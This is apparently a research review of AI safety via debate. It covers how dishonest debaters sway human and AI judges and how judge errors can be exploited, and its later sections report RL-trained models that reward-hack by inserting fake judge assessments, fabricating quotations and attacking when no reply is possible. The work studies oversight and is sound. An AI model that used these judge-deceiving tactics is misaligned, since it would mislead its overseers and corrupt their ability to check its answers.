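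The dishonest debater then argued that Perat had made Evelyn shoot her father. The honest debater replied that another woman had fired the gun while Evelyn watched. The dishonest debater quoted passages suggesting that only Evelyn and Perat were on the balcony, and the honest debater could not show that a second woman was there.

| Point in the debate | Judge's probability for the correct answer |
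|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| After round 1 | 35% |
| After round 2, when the honest debater first mentions another woman | 75% |
| After round 3, when the two sides dispute who was on the balcony | 33% |
| After round 4, when the honest debater still can't prove it | 1% |

Michael and colleagues say the debater thought lying was in their own best interest. The lie was probably unnecessary. A spy might shoot someone to protect her cover, so the killing didn't rule out that she had fooled Perat. The lie gave the opponent something to disprove, and by the end the judge was paying more attention to the balcony than to the question.

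The judge also overreacted to the exposed lie, because the quote about Perat's trust was still genuine. Before the length penalty, the judge would have scored about −1.6 by stopping at 33%, but scored −6.6 by stopping at 1%.

### Accusations that failed

In the debate about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the honest debater quoted a character explaining that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater replied that the character was lying, and that the honest debater was lying too by saying the character had no reason to. The judge asked for evidence and got none. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 85% to 91% and then 99%.

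In "The Princess and the Physicist", another dishonest debater tried to discredit the evidence in advance by telling the judge to be "super skeptical" of any definitive quote from the other side, because it would probably lack context. The judge replied that the honest debater had at least made an argument, and assigned a 75% probability to the correct answer.

A debater can correctly accuse the opponent of lying and still lose, as the dishonest debater did in the debate about the two doctors.

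These transcripts suggest that an accusation is most dangerous when the liar can prove that the honest debater said something false, even if the error is trivial, because a judge who asks for proof will stop only accusations that have none. There are too few transcripts to show how often accusations succeed.

### The exposed-lie rule

In their original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule automatically against anyone caught in a lie. If lies are easier to refute than true statements, the best strategy under this rule is never to lie. Michael and colleagues relaxed the rule because their debaters sometimes misread the stories and judges could not always tell whether someone had lied. They asked judges only to estimate which answer was correct. Even so, a norm developed that judges usually turned strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

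There is a good reason for a harsh rule. Suppose a debater has a 40% chance of winning, and a lie would raise it to 60% if the opponent doesn't expose it. If the judge simply disregards exposed lies, lying can only help. If exposure means losing, the lie pays only when

(1 − q) × 60% > 40%

where q is the chance of exposure. The debater should then tell the truth if the opponent would catch the lie more than a third of the time.

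But the rule also makes accusations valuable. Suppose the same debater falsely accuses the opponent, and the judge has a 10% chance of believing it. If a failed accusation carries no penalty, the debater's chance of winning rises from 40% to 46%. The judge could deter this by treating a disproved accusation as a lie. Accusing would then help the debater only if the judge had more than a 40% chance of believing it.

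Penalizing accusers who fail to convince the judge can silence honest debaters. Suppose a debater with a 60% chance of winning spots a real lie. If they have only a 55% chance of convincing the judge of it, and would lose the debate by failing, they should keep quiet. The judge therefore has to penalize accusers only when there is proof that the accusation is false, not whenever they fail to prove it. In many disputes, the judge will find no proof either way.

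Honest mistakes are a separate problem. Suppose opponents expose a false statement by the dishonest debater in 30% of debates and by the honest one in 10%, independently. When the judge sees only one debater caught, the probability that this debater is the dishonest one is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

An automatic ruling would be wrong in about a fifth of these debates. If honest debaters were so careful that opponents caught them only 1% of the time, it would be right about 98% of the time. This supports Michael and colleagues' expectation that penalizing exposed lies will become more useful as debaters improve. For now, a judge who applied the rule and went straight to 99% confidence would be overconfident.

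### Displays of cooperation

Liars can also win trust by being pleasant to deal with, as the consultant in "The Cool War" was. The New York participants thought a show of compliance was especially useful once the judge got suspicious. They concluded that judges should not believe someone just because that person engages with them.

They also advised everyone to be as cooperative as possible, answer even unimportant questions and hide any frustration. If honest and dishonest consultants both follow this advice, a helpful manner is not evidence of which answer is right.

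An offer to disclose everything can persuade people before the speaker discloses anything. In a consultancy about "The Desert and the Stars", the judge had to decide whether the highest position any woman held on a planet was servant or farmer. The consultant, defending "servant", said that the story mentioned farms only once and offered to paste in the whole text over five rounds. The judge's confidence in "servant" rose from 50% to 82%.

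The consultant then admitted misjudging the story's length, said this made it difficult to paste the whole thing, and gave another passage about farming. The judge's confidence slipped only from 82% to 81%, and ended at 98%. This consultant was honest and the answer was correct, but a liar could have made the same offer and the same excuse for not keeping it. The quotes and the denial may have persuaded the judge more than the offer did, but the judge could check only the quotes.

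### Admitting a weakness first

In the first speech, the dishonest consultant in "Muck Man" predicted that "debater B" would cite the reduced prison sentence, and called it a lesser motive. The judge pointed out that there was no debater B. Much later, the consultant reminded the judge of having "conceded from the get-go" that shorter sentences were a benefit. This sounded candid, but the conceded point was part of the correct answer.

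Trial lawyers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging information about yourself or your client before somebody else does. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested it with 257 students, who read or heard an assault trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In another the prosecutor revealed it, and in a third the defense lawyer mentioned it before the prosecutor did. According to Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, the 1993 study is one of many that found people judge a wrongdoer more favorably when the wrongdoer reveals the problem first.

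Kipling Williams told Purdue News that volunteering an old conviction makes the lawyer and client "look honest". Jurors also assume that the news can't be very bad if the lawyer brings it up willingly. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that mock jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging even when the lawyer didn't play it down, and whether or not the other side raised it again.

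In another mock trial, stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only when conditions kept jurors from thinking carefully about the arguments. Those jurors seemed to rely instead on how credible the speaker appeared.

People who confess can win more trust by adding details that reveal nothing more about the offense. In six experiments, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues had participants read about a politician or doctor who had done something wrong, such as accepting a donation from a prohibited source. Some versions added the person's reasons for confessing, such as not wanting to break the public's trust, or described how they had discovered the problem. Across the experiments, either addition made the person seem more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert. A liar can easily add such reasons to a confession, for example by claiming to value honesty.

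Dolnik and colleagues found that stealing thunder stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the tactic had been used on them. An opponent in a debate could do the same, but a liar could also accuse an honest debater of using the tactic when they were just being candid. The honest consultant in "End as a Hero" volunteered that the rival answer was factually true, then explained that it didn't answer the question. Calling that a trick would have been unfair, and if such accusations usually worked, honest experts would learn to admit less.

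It is safer for the judge to treat an admission as something to investigate. The judge of "Muck Man" could have asked for every passage about prison sentences as soon as the consultant mentioned them. In "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater admitted the mistake only after the liar had exposed it. Correcting it first might have made the debater look honest, though nobody has tested this in a debate.

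### Borrowed experts

A liar who lacks credibility can find a credible expert, who may be completely sincere. Lawyers do this openly when they hire expert witnesses, whose professional ethics require them to be impartial.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether forensic experts remain impartial. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how likely sexual offenders were to reoffend. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day training workshop, then returned weeks later and met a real lawyer. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense, but all of them scored the same four files. Those who thought the prosecution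 had hired them tended to give higher risk scores.

Murrie said that not every expert showed the bias and that most people in the field try to be objective. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to the expert's judgment, than on a more standardized risk scale. They suggest that experts come to feel part of a team, notice evidence that suits it, and depend on it for their income.

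*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that field studies show partisan patterns but can't establish whether these pressures cause them or lawyers simply hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie and colleagues could rule out the second explanation because they chose which side each expert would believe they were working for. In real cases, a lawyer can benefit from both effects.

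Otzipka and Volbert found a subtler bias when they gave 159 people trained in assessing witnesses a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that they had been hired by either the defense, a lawyer supporting the prosecution, or the court. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ reliably, but people working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side did. A structured method that made participants compare each piece of evidence with several explanations did not remove the difference.

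Many of the participants were students, so practicing experts may behave differently. But the result suggests that a judge who looks only at an expert's conclusion can miss bias, because an expert can give a fair overall rating and still supply one side with a slanted selection of evidence.

### Can an honest opposing expert repair the damage?

In 1993, the U.S. Supreme Court told trial judges to keep unreliable science out of court. It expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to protect jurors from any that got in. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, a review by the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, describes three decades of research on whether these safeguards work.

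In one experiment, Kovera and Lora Levett had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defense called a scientific expert. They varied the quality of the expert's research. Depending on the version, the prosecution called no expert, one who gave standard testimony, or one who criticized the defense expert's methods. An opposing expert made jurors more skeptical of both experts but no better at recognizing poor research. Jurors convicted more often whenever an opposing expert testified, whether the defense expert's research was good or bad.

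A liar with a weak case might want experts to disagree, because the jury will then give more weight to the rest of the evidence. If a defendant relies on sound science, for example, the prosecution only needs another expert to disagree, without having to refute the science.

In a mock trial with 155 participants, a prosecution witness made invalid claims about matching hairs. A defense expert who explained the limits of those claims increased not-guilty verdicts, while instructions from the judge had no effect. This doesn't show that jurors could have recognized valid evidence, because the hair evidence was invalid in every version. Jurors who had become suspicious of all experts would have voted the same way.

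Lawyers' objections don't help juries much either in telling good research from bad. Kovera describes a study in which 95% of lawyers said they would ask the court to exclude an expert's research, regardless of its quality. They questioned the design of the sound study as often as the design of the flawed ones.

The New York judges benefited more from an opponent than the mock jurors did. One likely reason is that the judges could question both sides and compare their claims with certified quotes from the same story. The jurors had only a fixed transcript, and they had to judge a dispute about research methods that few of them had studied. A debate judge who distrusts both sides can also stay at 50%, whereas a juror has to reach a verdict.

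The exceptions in Kovera's review fit this explanation. Opposing experts did help jurors when they used a visual demonstration to explain a study's flaws and how they undermined its conclusion. Cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group, which is fairly easy to explain, but didn't help them notice that a test failed to measure what it was supposed to. An opponent appears to repair the damage when the judge can see the flaw for themselves, but a judge who has to take the opponent's word for it will probably distrust both sides.

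### Anonymity, equal skill and fair penalties

Anonymity is the most direct defense against personal attacks. A debater who doesn't know the opponent's identity can't bring up past misconduct or a paid consultancy, the attacks that did so much damage in Ralph Barnes and colleagues' experiments.

But anonymity also hides facts that a judge should know, such as whether a debater has often deceived judges. A borrowed expert's employer may be relevant too. Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a group of 19 people who debate each other for months. The New York feedback form asked participants to guess who else had taken part.

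Debaters can also gain undeserved credibility by being more skilled than their opponents. If identical AI models argued both sides, as Michael and colleagues suggest, neither would have this advantage. Some personal attacks would also become pointless, since any criticism of the opponent's training or competence would apply equally to the debater making it.

Neither measure would have saved the honest debater in "Jupiter's Joke". The judge didn't know who the debaters were, and the mistake was a careless reading that anyone could have made. Equal skill doesn't make the exchange fair, because the accusation "B lied" takes two words, while a proper answer may take several hundred characters.

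The penalty therefore needs limits. A judge could require the accuser to quote the passage that proves the statement false, then ask whether the answer depends on that statement. The location of the emeralds, for example, did not affect the answer. If the answer does depend on the false statement, the judge can discard that statement and everything that depends on it, and trust the debater's other unsupported claims less. The judge should still trust certified quotes, because they are genuine whoever presents them. Michael and colleagues let participants develop their own norms and did not compare penalties, but they suggest that future judges could announce at the start how severely they will treat a lie.

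## Which weaknesses in judges do liars play on?

A liar can also win by tailoring a false answer to the judge. Some judges make up their minds too quickly or trust a first impression. Others already hold a belief that makes the false answer seem likely. With such judges, the liar may not need to hide evidence or discredit anyone.

### Stopping too early

Michael and colleagues published one debate as an example of a judge "jumping the gun". The debate was about "The Avenger", a story in which scientists create a superhuman, Robert, to fight alien invaders. In the opening scene, Robert has just killed Peter, one of the scientists. The judge had to decide whether Robert was conflicted about the killing, which was the correct answer, or fully persuaded by cold logic.

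The honest debater quoted Robert's line "A tear was trickling down my cheek." The dishonest debater summarized the plot and quoted a much later passage in which Robert calls himself "a being of logic". The judge objected that the honest debater relied on "early information", although the question was about the opening scene. Expecting "no follow up", the judge stopped with 70% on the false answer, before either debater had answered the other's best quotation. In another round, the honest debater could have used Robert's tear to challenge his claim to be a being of logic.

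Another round would have lowered this judge's score by only 0.05 points. A judge who is 70% sure expects to score about −0.88 by stopping. Continuing is worth the penalty if the judge expects the next round to move the 70% estimate by more than about 12 percentage points in either direction. A judge should stop at 70% only when fairly confident that neither debater has much left to say.

Michael and colleagues suggest a rule that adds a round after the opening speeches and whenever the judge changes their mind. Debaters can see the judge's comments and probabilities, so they could use the extra round to answer whatever changed the judge's mind. The rule also makes a surprise in the closing speech less effective. If the last speaker changes the judge's mind, the other side gets a reply, so an unanswered speech can only reinforce what the judge already thought.

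*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which describes training AI debaters with an AI judge, comes closest to testing this rule. When the researchers weakened the judge but let the first speaker rebut the critic, accuracy came close to what a stronger judge achieved without the rebuttal. Unlike an AI judge, though, an impatient person may get bored and not read the extra round carefully.

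### First impressions and style

Michael and colleagues blamed a false intuition for 13 of the 49 wrong verdicts in their human sessions, and rhetoric or style for only four. One consultant appealed to intuition when arguing about "The Cool War", a comedy about a spy who frames his own customers. To support the claim that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, the consultant cited the "historical reality" of Soviet cooperation with Cuba in the missile crisis. This was true but irrelevant to the story. The judge finally called the evidence "pretty close to being explicit". The judge's knowledge of the Cold War may have made Pashkov's remark about a "disturbance" seem clearer than it was.

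A judge can also reach the right verdict because of a debater's style rather than the arguments. Late in the debate over "The Princess and the Physicist", the dishonest debater, B, stopped arguing and asked the judge for a vote "because it would make me happy", adding emojis. The judge complained that the debate had taken too long and put 99% on the correct answer, "even if B's the honest debater", because the emojis were annoying. This judge could have voted against an honest debater who behaved the same way.

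The low count for style may only mean that few debaters tried to win that way. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion strategies of AI debaters. The debaters cited conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of the claims and rarely used stories or tried to build rapport. Neither experiment shows how well a liar could do by trying hard to charm the judge.

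A direct test would have to separate the advocate's skill from the strength of the case. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* describes researchers who did this by randomly assigning advocates to sides and having 20 AI models judge the cases. If a judge consistently favors one advocate under those conditions, the reason must be how that advocate argues.

### Judges who already hold a view

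Rahman and colleagues tested debate on judges who already had opinions, unlike those in New York. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. For each of several claims, the judges decided whether it was true or false, read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and then decided again. They could question the debaters between rounds.

Liars can exploit a judge's accurate beliefs as well as mistaken ones, because a belief that is correct in general can still mislead the judge about a particular claim. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may hesitate to accept the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

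| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

In a study by Rahman and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and skeptics. The abstract says that debate helped mainstream judges most, by 15.2 points against 4.7 for skeptics, but those figures compare accuracy after a debate with accuracy after a consultancy. The gap is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Among skeptics, debate's lead over consultancy was not statistically significant.

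Mainstream judges seem to have deferred too much to a lone consultant. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, 39.5% kept the right answer, compared with 60.9% of skeptics. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that, across both groups, judges adopted the answer of a consultant who disagreed with them about 60% of the time, although the paper says that disagreement often makes judges resist.

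Mainstream judges moved from a right answer to a wrong one less often when an opponent argued the other side, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies. After a debate, judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence, but only a third of those they had given with high confidence.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether liars do better when they know what the judge believes, using AI judges that imitated the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when both debaters knew the judge's beliefs and background, and 77.3% when neither did. Two equally informed debaters may cancel out each other's advantage, but the experiment didn't include a liar who knew more about the judge than the honest debater did.

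### False answers that fit false beliefs

Carro and colleagues designed their false answers to follow from a mistaken belief. In one debate, the judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The dishonest debater argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." This sounds convincing to anyone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The honest debater answered that Concorde began commercial service in 1976.

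Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, recruiting similar numbers with true and false general beliefs about the topics. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates without knowing what the judge believed. In the main experiment, 92 people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), as 19 people switched to the correct answer and four switched away from it. Most of those who began with the false general belief were still wrong after the debate, although their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

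Questioning a single consultant made another 80 people more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference of two people.

The debate result is encouraging but modest. With only 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval for final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The debate group also began about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate can partly correct judges who hold a false belief than that it makes them reliable.

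More time doesn't necessarily weaken a belief, either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. They became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Half also received questions the model had written to guide their research, but this gave them no overall advantage. An extra round of debate may also make a judge more confident in a wrong answer if the judge reads it looking for confirmation.

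In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates helped weaker AI judges less consistently than it helped people. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance.

Carro and colleagues also told models to adopt the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably already had many of the facts. The models may also have been following the instruction without holding the belief.

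### Jurors and professional judges

Legal training doesn't remove these weaknesses. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI advice in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) list a defendant's demeanor and the judge's own fatigue among the influences on professional judges. Neither helps much to predict whether the defendant will reoffend. They call such influences noise, but a lawyer can control demeanor by coaching a client to look remorseful.

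Instructions helped viewers notice dodged questions but didn't help the mock jurors who heard the invalid hair evidence. This may be because the viewers had a specific thing to check.

Practice with feedback has limits too, since it didn't cure the New York judges' overconfidence.

### Errors a liar can look for

The most dangerous weaknesses are the predictable ones. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and errs at random, so a second hearing of the same argument might go differently. Taking the majority verdict from several hearings would make the result more reliable. But it would not correct a mistake the judge makes every time, and a liar who knows about that mistake can steer every debate towards it.

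When AI judges make mistakes, they tend to accept wrong answers rather than reject right ones, which favors whoever is proposing a false answer. In 14 of the 20 sets of results that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the judges' mistakes were acceptances of wrong answers.

Even rare mistakes matter if a debater can seek them out. A judge who gets 100 out of 10,000 questions wrong is right 99% of the time on a random question. But if a liar can make every debate end on one of those 100, the judge will always be wrong. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

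In 2025, Geoffrey Irving put forward a partial remedy for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark some questions, and whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. His marks must satisfy

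Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

where R(x) = 1 means that Bob has marked question x, and μ is the distribution that says how often each question comes up. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such fraction of questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's argument depends on one judgment, Bob marks that question and wins. If she needs a majority of 100 separate judgments and 70 support her, Bob can reverse only ten, so she still wins 60 to 40. Like prover-estimator debate, the proposal rewards arguments that don't depend on any single step.

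Bob can't list marks for every possible question, so Irving borrows a method from cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Bob at the start, asks it about each question as it arises, and resets it each time. Testing the copy on random questions from μ shows whether it marks too many. Irving concedes that the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance.

Choosing μ is also hard. If it describes the questions people ordinarily face, a low error rate may not carry over to the strange questions that skilled debaters could reach. A commenter also objected that the questions relevant to one narrow subject, such as a particular drug, may be a tiny share of all ordinary questions, so Bob could mark all of them and defeat even a true argument.

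Measuring errors on the questions that debates actually reach would stop Bob from doing this. But it would also mean assuming that the judge is seldom wrong about questions a liar helped to choose, and a liar would try to make that assumption false.

Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was that larger teams of experts could recheck some of the judgments. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method finds roughly how much protection the system can have while staying useful, but doesn't show whether that is enough.

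### When a jury helps

In the Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) warned that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots, and proposed juries of several judges as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, meaning that one juror's mistake is a poor predictor of whether the others will make it too. If the jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

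Suppose three jurors are each right 70% of the time, independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

If three jurors are each right 70% of the time but all make the same mistakes, they always vote together, so the majority is also right only 70% of the time. If a liar finds a question that misleads most people, and each juror has a 40% chance of being right, adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

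| Jurors | One juror | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, independently | 70% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| Right 70% of the time, all making the same mistakes | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right 40% of the time on a misleading question, independently | 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |

After their experiments, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting judges who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Most of this gain came from the debates, because individual judges in the pooled data were already right 61.3% of the time after reading them. Weighting the votes made two more of the 72 groups correct.

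Discussion didn't make jurors more accurate. In another of the experiments, small groups discussed the question for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Discussion was riskier among AI judges. Carro and colleagues formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In panels of three, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the false answer. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time and the false answer 8.6% of the time. Requiring a unanimous verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

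The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models with different invented backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a false one 27.8% of the time. In panels of three, the reversal could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues can't say whether the models or the backgrounds caused the reversal, because they changed both together.

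Harrington and Stillwell asked GPT-4, Claude and Gemini to predict how jurors would respond to mock trials involving redacted confessions. The models repeatedly failed to reproduce real jurors' reasoning, and their errors were systematic across sex, ethnicity, education and politics. AI jurors given varied biographies may therefore still make the same mistakes as one another.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a test of every three-member jury drawn from five small AI models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. Choosing jurors whose mistakes don't overlap might work better, but that requires knowing which questions each of them will get wrong.

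## Do AI debaters trained to win learn the same tactics?

Most of the tactics described so far come from people, and early language models were poor at them. In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges working with a single GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it lied and 74% of the time when it was honest.

### Early AI liars

Some of the same researchers then tried a subject where the experts had a bigger advantage. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who had never programmed judged which of two outputs a short program would produce. Language models argued for one or both outputs. Each pilot had five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies.

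In the first pilot, with GPT-4 Turbo, the judges were right in all ten consultancies and eight of the ten debates. In one consultancy, the consultant had to argue that a program that counts the sentences beginning with the word "I" would return 1 for the text "Hello world". The correct answer was 0. When the judge pressed for evidence, the consultant said that the program had an "abstract evaluative condition" that the text met. A human debater might have tried the same evasion, but would probably have given a more plausible explanation.

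The second pilot used harder programs and Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Judges were right in nine of the ten consultancies and in eight debates. One consultant told the judge that 14 was less than 5 and refused to explain. Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct answer. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the model defending the correct answer also made more mistakes on them.

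The team dropped the project in this form, mainly because it couldn't get competent arguments for false answers. It did not treat the result as evidence against debate. If judges nearly always see through a liar who argues unopposed, the experiment can't show whether an opponent would protect them from a skilled liar. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, so these failures are weak evidence of how well a model could lie if its training rewarded lying.

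### Making debaters more persuasive

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made models more persuasive without retraining them. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model wrote several versions of each argument (16 in the main comparison) and another model picked the most persuasive. The questions were again about stories that the judges could not read.

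| Judge | No expert | Lone consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In a tournament between 20 AI debaters, models did better when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. But for consultants, which argue without an opponent, selecting more persuasive arguments helped the false answer more than the correct one, so judges became less accurate.

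This is encouraging for debate, but the debaters could quote verified passages from the stories, which helps the honest side. Sampling 16 arguments is also mild pressure, because it can only find tactics the model already uses occasionally.

### Training a model to convince a judge

Reinforcement learning applies much more pressure. The model makes many attempts at a task, receives a reward for each, and gradually becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model that stayed fixed during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

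In the simplest version, a solver called Alice submits an answer, the judge votes on it eight times, and her reward is the share of votes in her favor. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, Bob, who reads her solution and writes a short critique. Bob's reward is the remaining share of the votes. A third version rewards Alice for matching the correct answer, which shows roughly how well she could do with a perfect judge.

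| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% | Fell |
| Alice against Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% | Stayed roughly level |
| Alice alone, rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. That is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues admit that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is. The more important result is that, without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, or learning to earn the reward without doing the task. In a subject with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop the training.

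Alice learned several habits that impressed the judge. She wrote authoritatively, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. She also added fake assessments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her answers contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

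Alice gave one of her wrong answers to a puzzle in which a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in that order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes next. On that assumption, the order depends only on which of the first seven letters are left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

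But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 1 places where letter 9 could fall, plus the case in which it is already done. The correct total is

Σₖ₌₀⁷ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704

The judge repeated Alice's assumption and called her reasoning sound.

Nothing in the solution suggests that Alice knew about the other cases. Human debaters arguing for the false answer usually knew it was false, but a model can learn to be convincing without intending to deceive anyone. Its arguments may therefore mislead people the way a liar's do, even if it has no hidden belief that a questioner could uncover.

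### What the critic learned

Alice did not develop the same hacking habits when she faced Bob, though she still took shortcuts. Some of Bob's critiques were good. In one problem, Alice based her answer on a value that the conditions ruled out, and Bob explained this in a few sentences.

He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This won a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he almost never did. His instructions in one version were to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, and in another to make the strongest case against Alice. He ended up behaving the same way under both because the reward was the same.

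The researchers also had to limit Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. The word limit has a drawback, though, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

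Bob became much less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. He mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Certified quotes are meant to prevent made-up quotations, but here the judge could see the full solution and was still easily swayed. A reply from Alice helped the judge, but she too began using capital letters and accusing her opponent.

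Jonah Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend Bob's role in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare him to a highly motivated defense attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob may lie as long as this makes her answers better. But they were disappointed by his "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge".

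The comparison with an attorney is reasonable if the debate is only meant to produce Alice's answer. It is less reassuring for someone reading a debate to decide whether a particular answer is true, because that reader needs critiques that hold up when checked.

### Better answers from a worse judge

In 2026, another team ran a similar experiment with different models and got a more worrying result. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to make harsh, baseless attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

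Training can push the solver towards correct answers even while the critic deceives the judge most of the time. Suppose a judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this is why that team limited how long the model could reason. The other team reported only one training run for each version, so it is hard to tell which difference between the experiments mattered.

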